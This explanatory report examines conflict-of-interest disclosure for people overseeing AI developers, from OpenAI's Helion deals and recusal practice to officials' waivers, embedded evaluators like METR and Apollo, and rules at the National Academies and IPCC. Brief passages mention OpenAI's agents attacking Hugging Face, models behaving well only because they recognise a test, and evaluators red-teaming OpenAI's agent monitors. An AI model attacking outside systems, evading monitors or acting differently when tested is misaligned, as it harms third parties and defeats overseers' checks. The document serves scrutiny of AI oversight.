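None of these people could yet check the allegations against a public prospectus. OpenAI announced on 8 June that it had confidentially filed a draft, and SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock IPO* dates the filing to 22 May. OpenAI must publish the draft at least 15 days before presenting the offering to investors. Altman said in September that OpenAI would not list in 2026, and the draft was still confidential in November.

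### Would OpenAI have to disclose the Helion deals?

If OpenAI publishes a prospectus in 2027, the SEC's rule on related-party transactions (Item 404) would require it to report some of Altman's deals going back to the start of 2024. Helion is a good test of the rule because OpenAI rejected one deal with the company and accepted another.

His $1.7 billion stake in Helion was about 31% of the $5.4 billion at which investors had last valued the company. The true percentage may be lower, because the two figures come from different dates and share classes can differ in price. But Helion would have had to be worth more than $17 billion for his stake to fall below 10%, the level at which an exception could apply. Investors did not value it that highly even six months later.

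| Question | $500 million investment | Right to buy electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Is a related person involved? | Yes, Altman is OpenAI's chief executive and a director | Yes, for the same reason |
| Would OpenAI take part? | Yes | Yes |
| Is it worth more than $120,000? | Yes | Almost certainly |
| Does the exception for stakes below 10% apply? | No | No |
| Did OpenAI agree to it, or is it still considering it? | No, OpenAI refused | Yes, it agreed |
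| Would the rule require disclosure in 2027? | No | Almost certainly |

Item 404 covers transactions that have happened and those a company currently proposes to make, so it doesn't cover proposals the company has rejected. OpenAI would have had to disclose the $500 million plan in a prospectus published while it was seriously considering the plan, but not in one published after it said no. The rule would therefore not require OpenAI to tell readers in 2027 that Altman had made the request or that it had turned him down. The attorneys general asked for this information, which would be some of the best available evidence of whether the conflict policy works.

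The electricity deal is different because the possible sums are very large, though OpenAI may not know what it will pay or whether Helion will ever produce any power. At a hypothetical price of $50 per megawatt-hour, 50 gigawatts running all year would cost about $22 billion. OpenAI would have to estimate the value of the deal and of Altman's share in it, describe its procedure for approving such deals, and say if it had not followed that procedure. Investors would get at least an outline of the conflict policy that the board has kept private since 2024.

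Even a full disclosure could understate how much Altman stood to gain. If OpenAI had made the $500 million investment, it might have estimated his interest as 31% of that sum, or about $155 million. But at a valuation of $35 billion, his existing shares would have been worth around $11 billion on paper, a gain of more than $9 billion, before allowing for the new shares issued in the round. Item 404 also requires companies to disclose any other information about a deal that is material to investors. A careful lawyer would probably include the higher valuation, but a company could argue that it wasn't material.

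Several of Altman's other interests might not be disclosed. He and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, both own shares in Stripe, which processes some of OpenAI's payments. Brockman's shares are worth $471 million, according to ServerNews' *Президент OpenAI оказался владельцем долей в Cerebras и CoreWeave*, and the two men's stakes together are worth about $1.1 billion. Investors value Stripe at more than $100 billion, so the exception applies. Altman's seat on the board of Merge Labs would not count as a material interest on its own. Altman also asked SoftBank, a major investor in OpenAI, to invest in Helion, but Item 404 wouldn't cover that investment because OpenAI took no part in it.

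Investors will also have to separate personal conflicts from OpenAI's total spending on related parties, which is much larger. Wallstreetcn's *奥特曼私人提款机曝光，OpenAI埋6650亿暗雷* (2026), a hostile article that relays reporting by The Information, claims that 45% of OpenAI's spending in the first quarter of 2026 went to related parties. Accounting rules count major investors such as Microsoft as related parties, along with executives and their businesses. If the figure is right, most of that money probably paid for computing power and is weak evidence of a personal conflict for Altman.

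### How recusal works

Recusal means staying out of a decision because of a conflict of interest. Maria Lund, the invented director whose husband part-owns a data-centre firm, would go through four steps if the developer considered renting more space from that firm.

1. **Declaration.** Lund reports her husband's stake to the company, usually on a yearly form, and again when the contract comes up.
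2. **Decision.** The other directors, or a committee of them, decide whether the stake could affect her judgement and how much of the work she must avoid.
3. **Absence.** She leaves before the discussion starts, does not vote, and does not lobby her colleagues beforehand. Ideally, she doesn't receive the papers either.
4. **Record.** The secretary notes in the minutes what she declared, when she left and who made the decision.

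Outsiders normally see none of this. Forms and minutes are confidential, and the company may mention the recusal only if it has to disclose the contract. Companies still have a reason to handle conflicts properly, because Delaware law makes a deal involving a conflicted director harder to challenge if fully informed directors without a conflict approved it.

OpenAI told the public more than usual about its partnership with Reddit in May 2024. Its announcement disclosed that Altman was a Reddit shareholder and said that the chief operating officer had led the deal and the independent directors had approved it. Altman's shares had been worth more than $600 million when Reddit listed that March. He appeared to have stayed out of the decision. But when Musk's lawyer questioned him about the talks two years later, Altman said "I had other people in the room with me", which suggests that he attended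 some of them. He called this "a well-discussed standard corporate recusal". A stricter board would have kept him out of the talks as well as the final approval.

The larger problem with Helion is that recusal came too late. Altman testified that in late 2022 he asked OpenAI's board to explore working with the company and said it was a good deal. When OpenAI signed its first agreement with Helion in 2024, he was "recused from it on both sides" and did not sign, but by then his colleagues knew what he wanted. Employees who assess a chief executive's idea depend on him for their jobs, whether or not he attends the meeting, and the people who avoided the Slack channel were clearly uneasy. OpenAI's refusal to invest shows that this pressure can be resisted, at least when the proposal is weak enough.

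Whether a recusal removes a conflict also depends on who takes over the decision. The House Oversight Committee noted that Brockman holds a percentage of Altman's family fund and stakes in two startups that Altman backed. If Altman handed a decision about one of those companies to Brockman, much of the conflict would remain. Outsiders can judge a recusal only if they know who made the decision instead and what that person owned.

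Recusal also does not work for an interest that affects every decision. Lund can leave the room when the board discusses one contract, but if she owned $20 million of the developer's shares, she would have a stake in almost every model release. She could not recuse herself from all those decisions and still serve as a director.

### Directors with businesses or families of their own

Adam D'Angelo joined OpenAI's board in 2018. He runs Quora, whose product Poe gives users access to chatbots from several developers, so Quora buys from OpenAI and also competes with ChatGPT for users. In November 2023, after D'Angelo voted to dismiss Altman and stayed on the new board, some people suggested that Poe had influenced him. Altman publicly defended him, writing that D'Angelo had always been clear about the possible conflict, had recused himself when appropriate, and had offered to leave the board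 if the others thought it necessary.

Altman's defence is strong evidence on this point because D'Angelo had just voted to remove him. But Altman did not say which decisions D'Angelo had avoided. Separating Poe from a decision about what ChatGPT should do next would be much harder than staying out of a discussion about Quora's prices. Altman also promised that OpenAI would handle future conflicts with "full disclosure" and let the board decide how to respond. He probably meant disclosure to the board, since OpenAI's later policy stayed private.

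Bret Taylor co-founded Sierra, which sells AI agents that handle customer service. Investors valued it at $10 billion in September 2025. Sierra uses OpenAI's models, among others, and OpenAI sells businesses tools for building similar agents. When Sierra launched in February 2024, Taylor said he would stay out of OpenAI board discussions where the two companies' interests overlapped. The rule is sensible, but the overlap has grown as OpenAI has moved further into business software. The public can't see how often he recuses himself or who chairs the discussion in his place.

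If OpenAI were listed, Item 404 would probably cover purchases that Quora and Sierra make from OpenAI. The rule's exception for small stakes doesn't apply to a director who also runs the other company. Investors would see the value of the purchases, but not which decisions about competing products D'Angelo or Taylor had stayed out of, because the rule doesn't count competition as a transaction.

Some directors have dealt with a conflict by leaving the board. Reid Hoffman, a partner at the venture capital firm Greylock, resigned from OpenAI's board in March 2023 because his firm was investing in startups that might build on OpenAI's technology. His departure was public, and it didn't require a committee to manage the conflict or minutes to record how it was handled. But OpenAI lost an experienced director eight months before the board fired Sam Altman as chief executive.

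Shivon Zilis left OpenAI's board the same month. In 2021, while she was a director, she had twins with Musk. The public learned of this from a press report in 2022. Musk had left the board in 2018 and was setting up a rival by the time she resigned. A child's father would matter more to most people than a few shares, but a register of investments would not have included this conflict.

### What "no financial stake" leaves out

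The trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust own no shares in Anthropic and, according to Anthropic, "don't share in its profits". This is a significant safeguard, since the company is expected to be worth $1.5 trillion. A trustee who voted to replace a director after a reckless release would have no shares of her own to lose value. But Altman's case shows that someone can own no direct stake in a company and still stand to gain or lose a lot from how it does.

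Anthropic's announcements of new trustees don't include their pay. The amount matters because a trustee might be reluctant to risk losing a fee of $500,000, whereas a fee of $30,000 would mean little to Ben Bernanke.

Trustees may also own shares in companies that own part of Anthropic. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reported that Amazon's stake is capped at 12%. Suppose Amazon held the full 12%, worth $180 billion, and was itself worth $3 trillion. Anthropic would then account for 6% of the value of each Amazon share, and a trustee with $500,000 of Amazon shares would indirectly hold $30,000 of Anthropic. That is too little to worry about. A large holding in a chipmaker or a rival could matter more, and a promise about Anthropic's own equity doesn't cover either.

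The funding of trustees' employers is a more serious gap in disclosure, because several trustees have run charities or research institutes that depend on donations. Zachary Robinson, whose departure Anthropic announced in January 2026, was chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism while he was a trustee. The centre's largest funder has been Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Most of that organisation's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and early investor in Anthropic, and his wife. Robinson owned no shares, but the wealth of his employer's main donor depended partly on the company he helped oversee. Robinson may never have thought about this connection, and readers of the announcement could not have considered it unless they already knew who funded the centre.

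This kind of tie could become more common. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and Rijo reported that two charities already hold Anthropic shares, which Dario Amodei votes on their behalf. Donors like these often support global health charities such as Neil Buddy Shah's. If the founders gave it money, Shah would still have no financial stake in Anthropic in the usual sense, but he would have a good reason not to offend them. A think tank that took the company's donations would also have a good reason not to offend it.

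A job at the company is another possible reward. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar took one at Anthropic seven months after he joined its trust. The move doesn't show that he was lenient with the company as a trustee, and Anthropic might have wanted him because he wasn't. But the public doesn't know when he and Anthropic began to discuss the job, or whether he stopped voting on trust business once they did.

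Friendships are the hardest ties to disclose, partly because people disagree about what counts as a friendship. But when Open Philanthropy announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017, it disclosed that its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, shared a house with Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI, and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Anthropic, which the Amodeis co-founded, mentioned none of these ties in 2023 when it announced that Christiano would be a trustee overseeing the company.

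## What do officials, evaluators and auditors disclose?

Paul Christiano sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and is a Senior Tech Advisor at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of the US Commerce Department that tests OpenAI's models. Officials like him must follow disclosure rules that Congress wrote long before AI was a public concern. Outside evaluators who examine models for developers mostly write their own disclosure rules.

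### What Christiano's recusal covers

When the OpenAI Foundation announced Christiano's appointment, it said in a footnote that he would recuse himself in his government work "from all OpenAI-related matters as well as all model evaluations". That includes evaluations of other companies' models, which matters because a bad result for Anthropic or Google could be good for OpenAI.

This recusal has a cost for the government, because evaluating models was a large part of what Christiano did at CAISI and its predecessor.

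Some of the agency's other work is harder to classify. Suppose CAISI drafts guidance on how developers should stop thieves from copying their models. Christiano could work on it under a lenient reading of the footnote, because it isn't a model evaluation and it concerns every developer, but not under a strict reading, because OpenAI would have to spend money to follow it. The Foundation didn't say who decides such questions, or when the recusal began. The date matters because he and OpenAI had presumably been discussing the seat for some time.

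The footnote also applies only to his government job. At OpenAI, he can still take part when the Safety and Security Committee discusses CAISI, for example if the agency asks for earlier access to a model. Federal law makes it a crime for officials to reveal trade secrets they learn at work, but he may still remember confidential details of rivals' models, such as how well their safeguards held up.

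Press reports made the arrangement unclear. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) described his government role in the past tense and said he was joining the boards of both the Foundation and the company, though he is only an observer on the company's board. Financial News (2026) wrote that he had "previously led" CAISI's AI safety efforts, and mentioned suspicions that AI companies recruit from government to influence regulation. A reader of either report could easily have thought that he had left the government and had no conflict of interest there to manage.

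Christiano disclosed two other relevant facts only because somebody asked. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, where his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* was also posted, asked whether he owned OpenAI shares. Christiano replied that he owned none and had owned none when he joined the government. He also confirmed that he had signed OpenAI's standard exit agreement, which worried other commenters because it restricted criticism of the company. He had not discussed the agreement publicly before. OpenAI said in 2024 that it was releasing most former employees from their promises not to criticise it, so the agreement may no longer restrict him much.

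### What American officials must disclose

The main federal law on officials' conflicts, 18 U.S.C. 208, makes it a crime for an official to take a personal and substantial part in a "particular matter" that would directly and predictably affect their finances. The law treats some others' financial interests as the official's own, including those of a spouse, a minor child, any organisation the official serves as a director or employee, and any organisation with which the official is negotiating a job. A wilful violation can lead to five years in prison.

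Christiano therefore has a conflict under this law even though he owns no shares. He is a director of the Foundation, which owns about 26% of OpenAI, so the law treats the Foundation's financial interests as his. The law would have required much of his recusal anyway. His promise to avoid all model evaluations probably goes further than the law requires, because it would often be hard to show that a rival's test result had a direct and predictable effect on OpenAI's value.

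The law may also settle some of the cases the footnote leaves open. A "particular matter" can be a decision focused on one company or a small, identifiable group of companies, but not a broad policy that affects much of the economy. Guidance aimed only at the five or six largest AI developers might well qualify. But CAISI's guidance is normally voluntary, which makes its effect on OpenAI's finances less certain.

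An official with a conflict can sell the asset, stay out of the matter or obtain a waiver. For the usual kind of waiver, the official must disclose the interest in full to whoever is responsible for their appointment. That person must then conclude in writing that the interest is "not so substantial" as to be likely to affect the integrity of the official's work. The public can request a copy of the waiver. Small holdings don't need a waiver. For instance, an official who owns up to $15,000 of a listed company's shares can usually take part in a decision about that company.

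Senior officials also file a public report, Form 278e. They must list most assets worth more than $1,000, outside positions, debts and major sources of income, along with much of the same information about their spouses and dependent children. They give values in broad bands. They must also report most share trades of more than $1,000 within 45 days.

Many lower-ranking officials file a confidential form that only their agency reads. Advisers who work 60 days a year or less usually don't have to file the public form either. Whether Christiano has to file it depends on his pay and how many days he works, and the Foundation mentioned neither.

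### David Sacks's waivers

In December 2024 Donald Trump chose David Sacks, a venture capitalist, as his White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Sacks served as a special government employee, a category for people expected to work no more than 130 days a year, which let him keep working at his firm, Craft Ventures. The White House counsel, David Warrington, gave him a conflict-of-interest waiver for cryptocurrency in March 2025 and another for AI that June.

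Warrington wrote in the first waiver that Sacks and his firm had sold more than $200 million of cryptocurrency-related investments, of which at least $85 million belonged to Sacks. According to the second, Sacks had sold or was selling most of his AI investments. Warrington concluded each time that the remaining interests were not large enough to be likely to affect Sacks's work.

The New York Times examined Sacks's financial disclosures in November 2025 and counted 708 technology investments. At least 449 were in companies with some connection to AI, but the filings classed 438 of those as software or hardware companies. The newspaper also noted that the filings didn't give the value of the AI and cryptocurrency investments he had kept, or say when he had sold the others.

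Kathleen Clark, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis who studies government ethics, argued that the waivers lacked rigorous, objective analysis. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that Sacks was guiding the country's policy on cryptocurrency while leading a firm that invested in it, which the law would normally forbid.

Sacks dismissed the Times's article as a "nothing burger", and his lawyers accused the newspaper of setting out to find conflicts that didn't exist. His spokeswoman said that he had followed the rules for special government employees, that government ethics officials had told him which kinds of AI investment he needed to sell, and that the job had cost him money. The White House said he had dealt with his potential conflicts and that his experience was valuable to the president's agenda.

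The count of 449 companies probably exaggerates the problem, since nearly every software company now claims to use AI and government policy will barely affect most of them. Sacks also gave up some profitable investments. But he mostly defended himself by saying he had followed the rules, while his critics questioned whether he should have received the waivers at all. Nobody outside the White House can judge that without knowing how much he kept, because an official who has sold 99% of $1 billion in AI shares still has $10 million of them.

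Another weakness is that the law leaves the decision to whoever appoints the official, and that person usually wants the official to do the job. Warrington worked for the president who had picked Sacks. OpenAI's directors are in a similar position when they decide whether a colleague's outside business is a problem. But the public could read Warrington's reasoning and dispute it, while OpenAI has kept its conflict of interest policy private.

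### Who chooses the embedded evaluators?

Developers have agreed to let some outsiders see much more than CAISI's reports reveal. In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed that AI companies take in embedded evaluators, outsiders with access comparable to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this and OpenAI promised to match it. Such access is needed because people inside a company usually know about a failure long before anyone else does, as Gadinis argued with examples from Equity Funding in 1973 to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2022. Gadinis also thought that Anthropic still had the most to do on monitoring.

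Each company picks its own evaluators. In September Anthropic named its first, Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. On 15 October it announced that six employees of METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI agents, had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. Anthropic sorts evaluators into three tiers, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the second see more and can publish without approval. Those in the third also have employee-like access.

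| Evaluator | Access at Anthropic | Right to publish | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Third tier, roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | No approval needed; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can criticise in public | Takes no payment for risk assessments, but uses free access to models |
| SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | First tier; reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval | Not given in the coverage |
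| Faculty | Still under discussion in October | Still under discussion in October | Its owner has a large partnership with Anthropic |

Faculty has the most awkward conflict of interest, because its owner, Accenture, has formed a partnership with Anthropic to expand independent assessment of AI. The Korea Times reported that Anthropic will put in at least $1 billion over five years and Accenture another $1 billion. Even if Faculty's staff are honest, a damning report on Anthropic would put them in conflict with their owner's partner. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators "are only useful if people can trust what they report". Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* quoted critics who compared private AI auditors with accountants. The best-known example of a conflicted accountant is Arthur Andersen,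 which in 2000 earned about $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for other work there.

The public at least knows about the partnership. It has much less information about OpenAI, which by mid-October had not presented a plan for its own embedded evaluators, according to Tom's Hardware. OpenAI has, however, given outsiders temporary access. A METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent three weeks trying to get past the systems OpenAI uses to monitor its agents and found several new weaknesses, according to METR's *Updates* of 22 October.

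### What evaluators may publish

Amodei had said that evaluators should publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". But people familiar with the private negotiations told Reuters that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic had apparently become more flexible by 8 October, according to the Reuters story, which The Indian Express carried as *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*.

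Anthropic said this description didn't fit all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods and conclusions, but that it kept the right to approve reports by new evaluators until they had established a working relationship. OpenAI said that it redacted confidential information but didn't seek to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. It has also called for evaluators to disclose their methods and conflicts of interest.

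AI companies reasonably worry that an evaluator who spends months inside Anthropic, for example, could take valuable secrets to a competitor. One proposal would bar anyone embedded at one developer from working inside another at the same time. But a model's design can be both a trade secret and part of the evidence that the model is dangerous. If a company removes that evidence from an evaluator's report, readers may be unable to tell whether the conclusion is justified.

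Evaluators also have to think about whether the company will give them access again. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, METR and Redwood planned a two-day visit to OpenAI to investigate. The visit grew to six days over three trips. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last trip, after they pointed out gaps. They changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but said that OpenAI's redactions removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

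They also admitted worrying that the report might deter other developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents, and said this had affected how they drafted, edited and redacted it. The admission is unusually frank. Readers can expect some restraint in the report, but they can't know how it would have read without that worry. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know, "whether explicitly or implicitly", that they give something up in return for their privileged access.

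### METR's money and conflicts

METR publishes more about its funding than most charities. It lists many of its donors, including Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and Britain's AI Security Institute. It says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and can't take donations from employees of the leading developers. METR's *Featured Research* adds that the organization accepts no payment for its risk assessments. Fundraising doesn't seem to be its main constraint, since it secured about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026.

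METR accepts "significant free tokens" from developers. Companies sell use of their models by the token, so this amounts to free computing. METR's tests would be expensive without the tokens, and a developer that withdrew them would also withdraw the access METR needs to run the tests. METR discloses that it receives the tokens but doesn't state their value on its main page.

METR's donor list leaves out some indirect ties. It names the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose recommendations have brought METR money, but doesn't mention that the fund's main backer, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. This is a weak reason to doubt METR's work on Anthropic, since Tallinn is best known for worrying about AI risk and probably wants METR to be tough on every company. Readers would still want to find such connections in one place. METR also began as a project of the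 Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, and now checks the company whose safety committee he sits on.

The public is told less about individual staff. METR names its technical employees but doesn't list their investments. It promises to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose the rest in its reports on companies. That rule is sensible if METR applies it strictly, because readers learn about a conflict alongside the finding it might have affected. But METR decides what counts as a conflict, and its confidentiality policy, outlined in *How we protect confidential information* (2026), allows it to keep some information about its funding and its dealings with developers private.

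METR is quite open in its reviews about what it can't show. METR (2026) read the unredacted version of Anthropic's report on whether its Claude Opus 4.6 model might commit sabotage, and assessed whether Anthropic's redactions were justified and fairly balanced against the public's interest in transparency. It also tried to mark where its own conclusions depended on evidence readers couldn't see.

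Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, takes the opposite view of payment. It said in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that it generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market price. It refuses work where the fee depends on the result, and takes no other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. It also keeps staff with a financial interest in a company out of that company's evaluation.

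METR's donor-funded approach is safer as long as donors keep giving. Apollo's fee-based approach may be easier to extend to dozens of evaluators, since there probably aren't enough donors to pay for all of them, but an evaluator that depends on fees has more reason to keep its clients happy. Readers can take this into account only if reports include who paid and roughly how much.

### Rules for auditors and EU experts

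State legislators have started to write rules for AI auditors. The version of California's AB 1405 before the state Senate in 2025 would make auditors enrol with the state's Government Operations Agency before carrying out any audit required by state law. The agency would publish information about them and give people a way to report misconduct. The bill would also bar auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of finishing its audit. The same rule for trustees would have stopped Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar from moving straight from Anthropic's trust to a job at the company.

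A register like this tells the public less about auditors' competence, because enrolling doesn't test it. Someone who had audited only hiring software could be listed beside a specialist in dangerous capabilities. The register would also do little by itself to reduce severe AI risk, because California's SB 53 doesn't require an outside safety audit.

Illinois' SB 315 requires developers to have an audit. How much this achieves depends on who may do the audit. If a developer can choose its auditor, pay it and replace it the next year, the auditor will still have a reason to please the developer. Any rule on auditors' competence also has to be specific. Experience of checking a company's paperwork, for instance, is poor preparation for judging whether a model behaved well only because it recognised a test.

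The European Union has the clearest rule on what experts must publish. Its AI Act provides for a scientific panel to advise the AI Office, which enforces the Act's rules for general-purpose models. The panel can also alert the office to a model that may pose a serious risk. Under Article 68, members must have expertise in AI and be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. Each must make a public declaration of interests, and the AI Office must have procedures to prevent and manage conflicts.

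These rules would exclude many of the people who know the most about advanced models. Christiano could hardly join the panel while he is a director of the charity that controls OpenAI. An academic with no job at a developer might qualify, but this would be less clear if a developer funded their research.

### How directors compare

None of these rules requires people to publish their opinions on AI risk, and directors don't have to either. The groups differ in what the public learns about their expertise and interests.

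| Person | Expertise | Investments | Other conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director of a listed developer | Recent career, and why the person should serve | Shares in the developer, but not in rivals or suppliers | Deals above $120,000, with large exceptions |
| Senior US official | No requirement | Most assets above $1,000, in broad bands | Outside positions; waivers on request |
| Less senior or part-time US official | No requirement | Usually confidential | Waivers on request |
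| METR employee | No legal requirement | None listed for individuals | Conflicts that METR couldn't remove, in its reports |
| Member of the EU's scientific panel | Must have expertise in AI | Covered by a public declaration of interests | Covered by the same declaration |

The rules that apply to Maria Lund, the invented director, depend on her job. While she is a director of a listed developer, investors might never hear of her husband's $1.6 billion stake in the data-centre firm. If she became a senior official, she would have to list the stake on her public form, though only as "over $1,000,000", the top band for an asset that belongs solely to a spouse. She would also commit a crime if she took part, without a waiver, in a decision that would directly affect the firm's finances.

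Officials face stricter disclosure rules than company directors because officials use public power, while securities law mainly protects people who buy shares. A senior official who owns $2,000 of shares in a chipmaker has to report them even if her job has nothing to do with AI. But a director of Anthropic could own $20 million of the same shares and vote on whether to release a dangerous model, and Regulation S-K would not require the company to disclose the shares.

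## How do other expert bodies treat interests and opinions?

Scientific panels, courts and banks also rely on the judgement of a few people, and they have had much longer than AI developers to decide what outsiders should know about those people. Their rules usually disqualify someone for having a financial stake in the outcome, but not for having a strong opinion. The rules differ on whether people should announce their opinions and on who checks their competence.

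None of these rules fits an AI developer exactly, because a director owes duties to a company and makes decisions that bind it, while a scientific panel member advises the public and leaves the decision to others.

### The National Academies

The US National Academies are private institutions that advise the government on science, engineering and medicine. For each study, they appoint a volunteer committee that tries to reach a consensus and publishes a report.

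The National Academies' *Policy on Composition and Balance, Conflicts of Interest, and Independence* (2021) bars anyone with a financial conflict of interest from these committees. A person has a conflict if the committee's conclusions could directly and predictably affect their own finances, those of a spouse, partner or dependent child, or those of an organisation that employs them, pays them for advice or has them on its board. Holdings below $15,000 and diversified funds don't count. The Academies can make an exception only if they can't find anyone else available with the necessary expertise and no conflict. They must then publish the conflict on their website and in the report.

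The Academies are more lenient about opinions. Someone with strong views can serve on a committee if new evidence could still change her mind, although the Academies may then have to appoint others who disagree with her. When the Academies form the committee, and again in its report, they must disclose any public statement she has written in the past five years that takes a position on a central issue. They must also disclose her recent ties, paid or unpaid, to organisations that have taken a public position on such an issue.

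Suppose the Academies were studying whether the government should limit AI data centres for safety reasons, and considered Maria Lund, the invented director from earlier sections, for the committee. Her husband's $1.6 billion stake in a data-centre firm would keep her off it. If he sold the stake, she could serve even though she believes there is a one in ten chance that humans will lose control of AI. The Academies would have to disclose that estimate if she had published it in an article, but not if she had only mentioned it to friends.

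The public can comment on proposed members before the work is far along. The Academies screen provisional members in writing, then post their names and short biographies, as a 1997 law requires, and normally take comments for 20 days. They can change the membership in response, but don't have to.

The Animal Welfare Institute (AWI), a campaign group, made one such comment about a committee on whether medical research needs monkeys and other primates. AWI's *National Academies' Curious Conflict of Interest Criteria* pointed out that 10 of the 13 provisional members had used animals in research. Only three had expertise in the alternatives, and two of those also used animals. The group would probably have disliked almost any committee that scientists chose, but anyone could check its count against the members' biographies.

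After revelations that some members had not disclosed ties to industry, the Academies began in 2017 to print members' conflicts in the reports themselves (Taylor, *National Academies Revise Conflict of Interest Policy*). The watchdog POGO (2021) complained that even the new policy let people with potentially problematic interests serve. For example, a scientist whose paid consulting for a chipmaker ended last month could serve as long as the Academies disclosed it, though she would be disqualified if she were still consulting.

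A list of the positions each director has taken publicly in the past five years would suit a company board well. It would take little work to compile, and no one would have to invent an opinion. Paul Christiano's list would include his personal statement and his lectures. Another director's might be empty, which investors would also find useful to know. Public comment on candidates would suit Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust better than an ordinary board, because the trustees choose their own successors and shareholders have no vote on them. However, it might deter some good candidates.

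The Academies' ban on conflicts would not work for a company's board. The Academies count a seat on the board of an affected organisation as a conflict, so the same rule would stop every director from voting on her own company's models. An Academies committee also has one defined task, so staff can compare a member's interests with it in advance, whereas directors deal with whatever comes up for years. The Academies have a separate policy for the committees that oversee their own institution, which suggests they don't think one rule suits both jobs.

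### The climate panel's line between bias and conflict

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, adopted its first conflict-of-interest policy in 2011. The year before, an outside review had noted questions about the IPCC chair's work as an adviser and board member for energy companies. The reviewers did not investigate those questions but recommended a rigorous policy, according to a passage that Curry (2011) quoted.

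The current version, IPCC (2024), defines bias as a strongly held point of view on an issue. The IPCC expects its authors to have such views and tries to balance them when it chooses each team. A person has a conflict of interest if they could gain directly and materially from a report's conclusions. A sincerely held view is not a conflict if the author doesn't stand to profit from it.

The distinction is clear for a shareholder but less clear for someone whose job depends on holding a particular opinion. Suppose a member of a safety committee also runs a charity that campaigns to slow AI down. She owns no shares, but her charity might lose donors if she approved a powerful model. Under the IPCC's narrower wording she has only a bias, because she would make no direct material gain. But elsewhere the same policy defines a conflict to include any professional or other interest that could significantly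 impair a person's objectivity, and it lists a seat on an advocacy group's board as something authors may need to declare. The broader definition is safer for AI overseers, since many work for organisations with a position on AI.

The IPCC also counts a pending application for a particular job as a current interest, but not the mere possibility of applying later. If Anthropic's trust had used this rule, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar would have had to declare any application he made for a job at the company while he was still a trustee.

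The IPCC requires its authors to declare patents that its work might affect, but it keeps their forms confidential and destroys them five years after their assessment ends. Thorstensen reviewed the IPCC's writing teams in *Patent-holders on expert committees* and found that patent-holders were most common on the teams covering infrastructure, industry and transport.

The IPCC makes one exception to this secrecy. It can keep an author with a conflict that can't be resolved if the author has something unique to contribute and the conflict won't damage the report. A committee must then publish the conflict and its reasons for letting the author continue. OpenAI's board could do the same for its chair, Bret Taylor, who also runs Sierra, a company whose business overlaps with OpenAI's. The directors could explain in a page why they think this is acceptable and which discussions he leaves.

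Balancing opinions is harder to copy. An IPCC assessment has hundreds of authors, whereas Anthropic's trust has five seats and its safety and risk committee has two members. A scientific report can also describe a disagreement and let readers weigh it, but a board has to decide whether to release a model. Suppose two members of a five-person committee want to delay a model, two want to release it, and one is undecided. The committee looks balanced, but whoever chose the undecided member may have decided the outcome.

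### A legal duty of balance, and how weakly it works

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires many of the committees that advise the US federal government to have members who are "fairly balanced" in the points of view they represent and the functions the committee has to perform.

In practice, an agency considers who the committee's advice could affect, works out which expertise and perspectives it needs, then looks for candidates and chooses among them. Until December 2025, an agency that set up a committee on its own authority also had to write a membership balance plan. The General Services Administration (GSA), which oversees the system, advised in *Preparing Membership Balance Plans* that the numbers on each side need not be equal and that each agency could decide how to achieve balance. GSA has since dropped the plan requirement as part of a deregulatory overhaul, but the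 law still requires committees to be balanced.

Agencies often judge a person's point of view by their job. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* (2023) says an agency's plan for choosing committee members could sort candidates into categories such as individual expertise or the interests they represent. Brown (2008), in *Fairly Balanced*, found that officials apply a double standard, assessing experts by their professional competence and representatives by their political interests. An agency can therefore appoint an AI researcher without finding out whether she thinks the technology is dangerous.

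The category the agency chooses for Lund also affects what it learns about her finances. It reviews experts for conflicts of interest because they count as temporary government employees, but it doesn't review representatives of outside groups, because the government expects them to be partial. Congress's audit agency, GAO, found in 2004 that some agencies were avoiding the review by appointing experts as "representatives" of their own field. If Lund joined a committee as the nuclear industry's representative, the agency wouldn't have to ask about her husband's data centres.

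Lawsuits claiming that a committee is unbalanced have had mixed success. In 2008, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit rejected a public health group's challenge to the membership of committees that advise on trade, because it found that the law gave judges no usable standard for measuring balance. The appeals court in Boston disagreed in 2020 and let scientists challenge how the Environmental Protection Agency chose its advisers.

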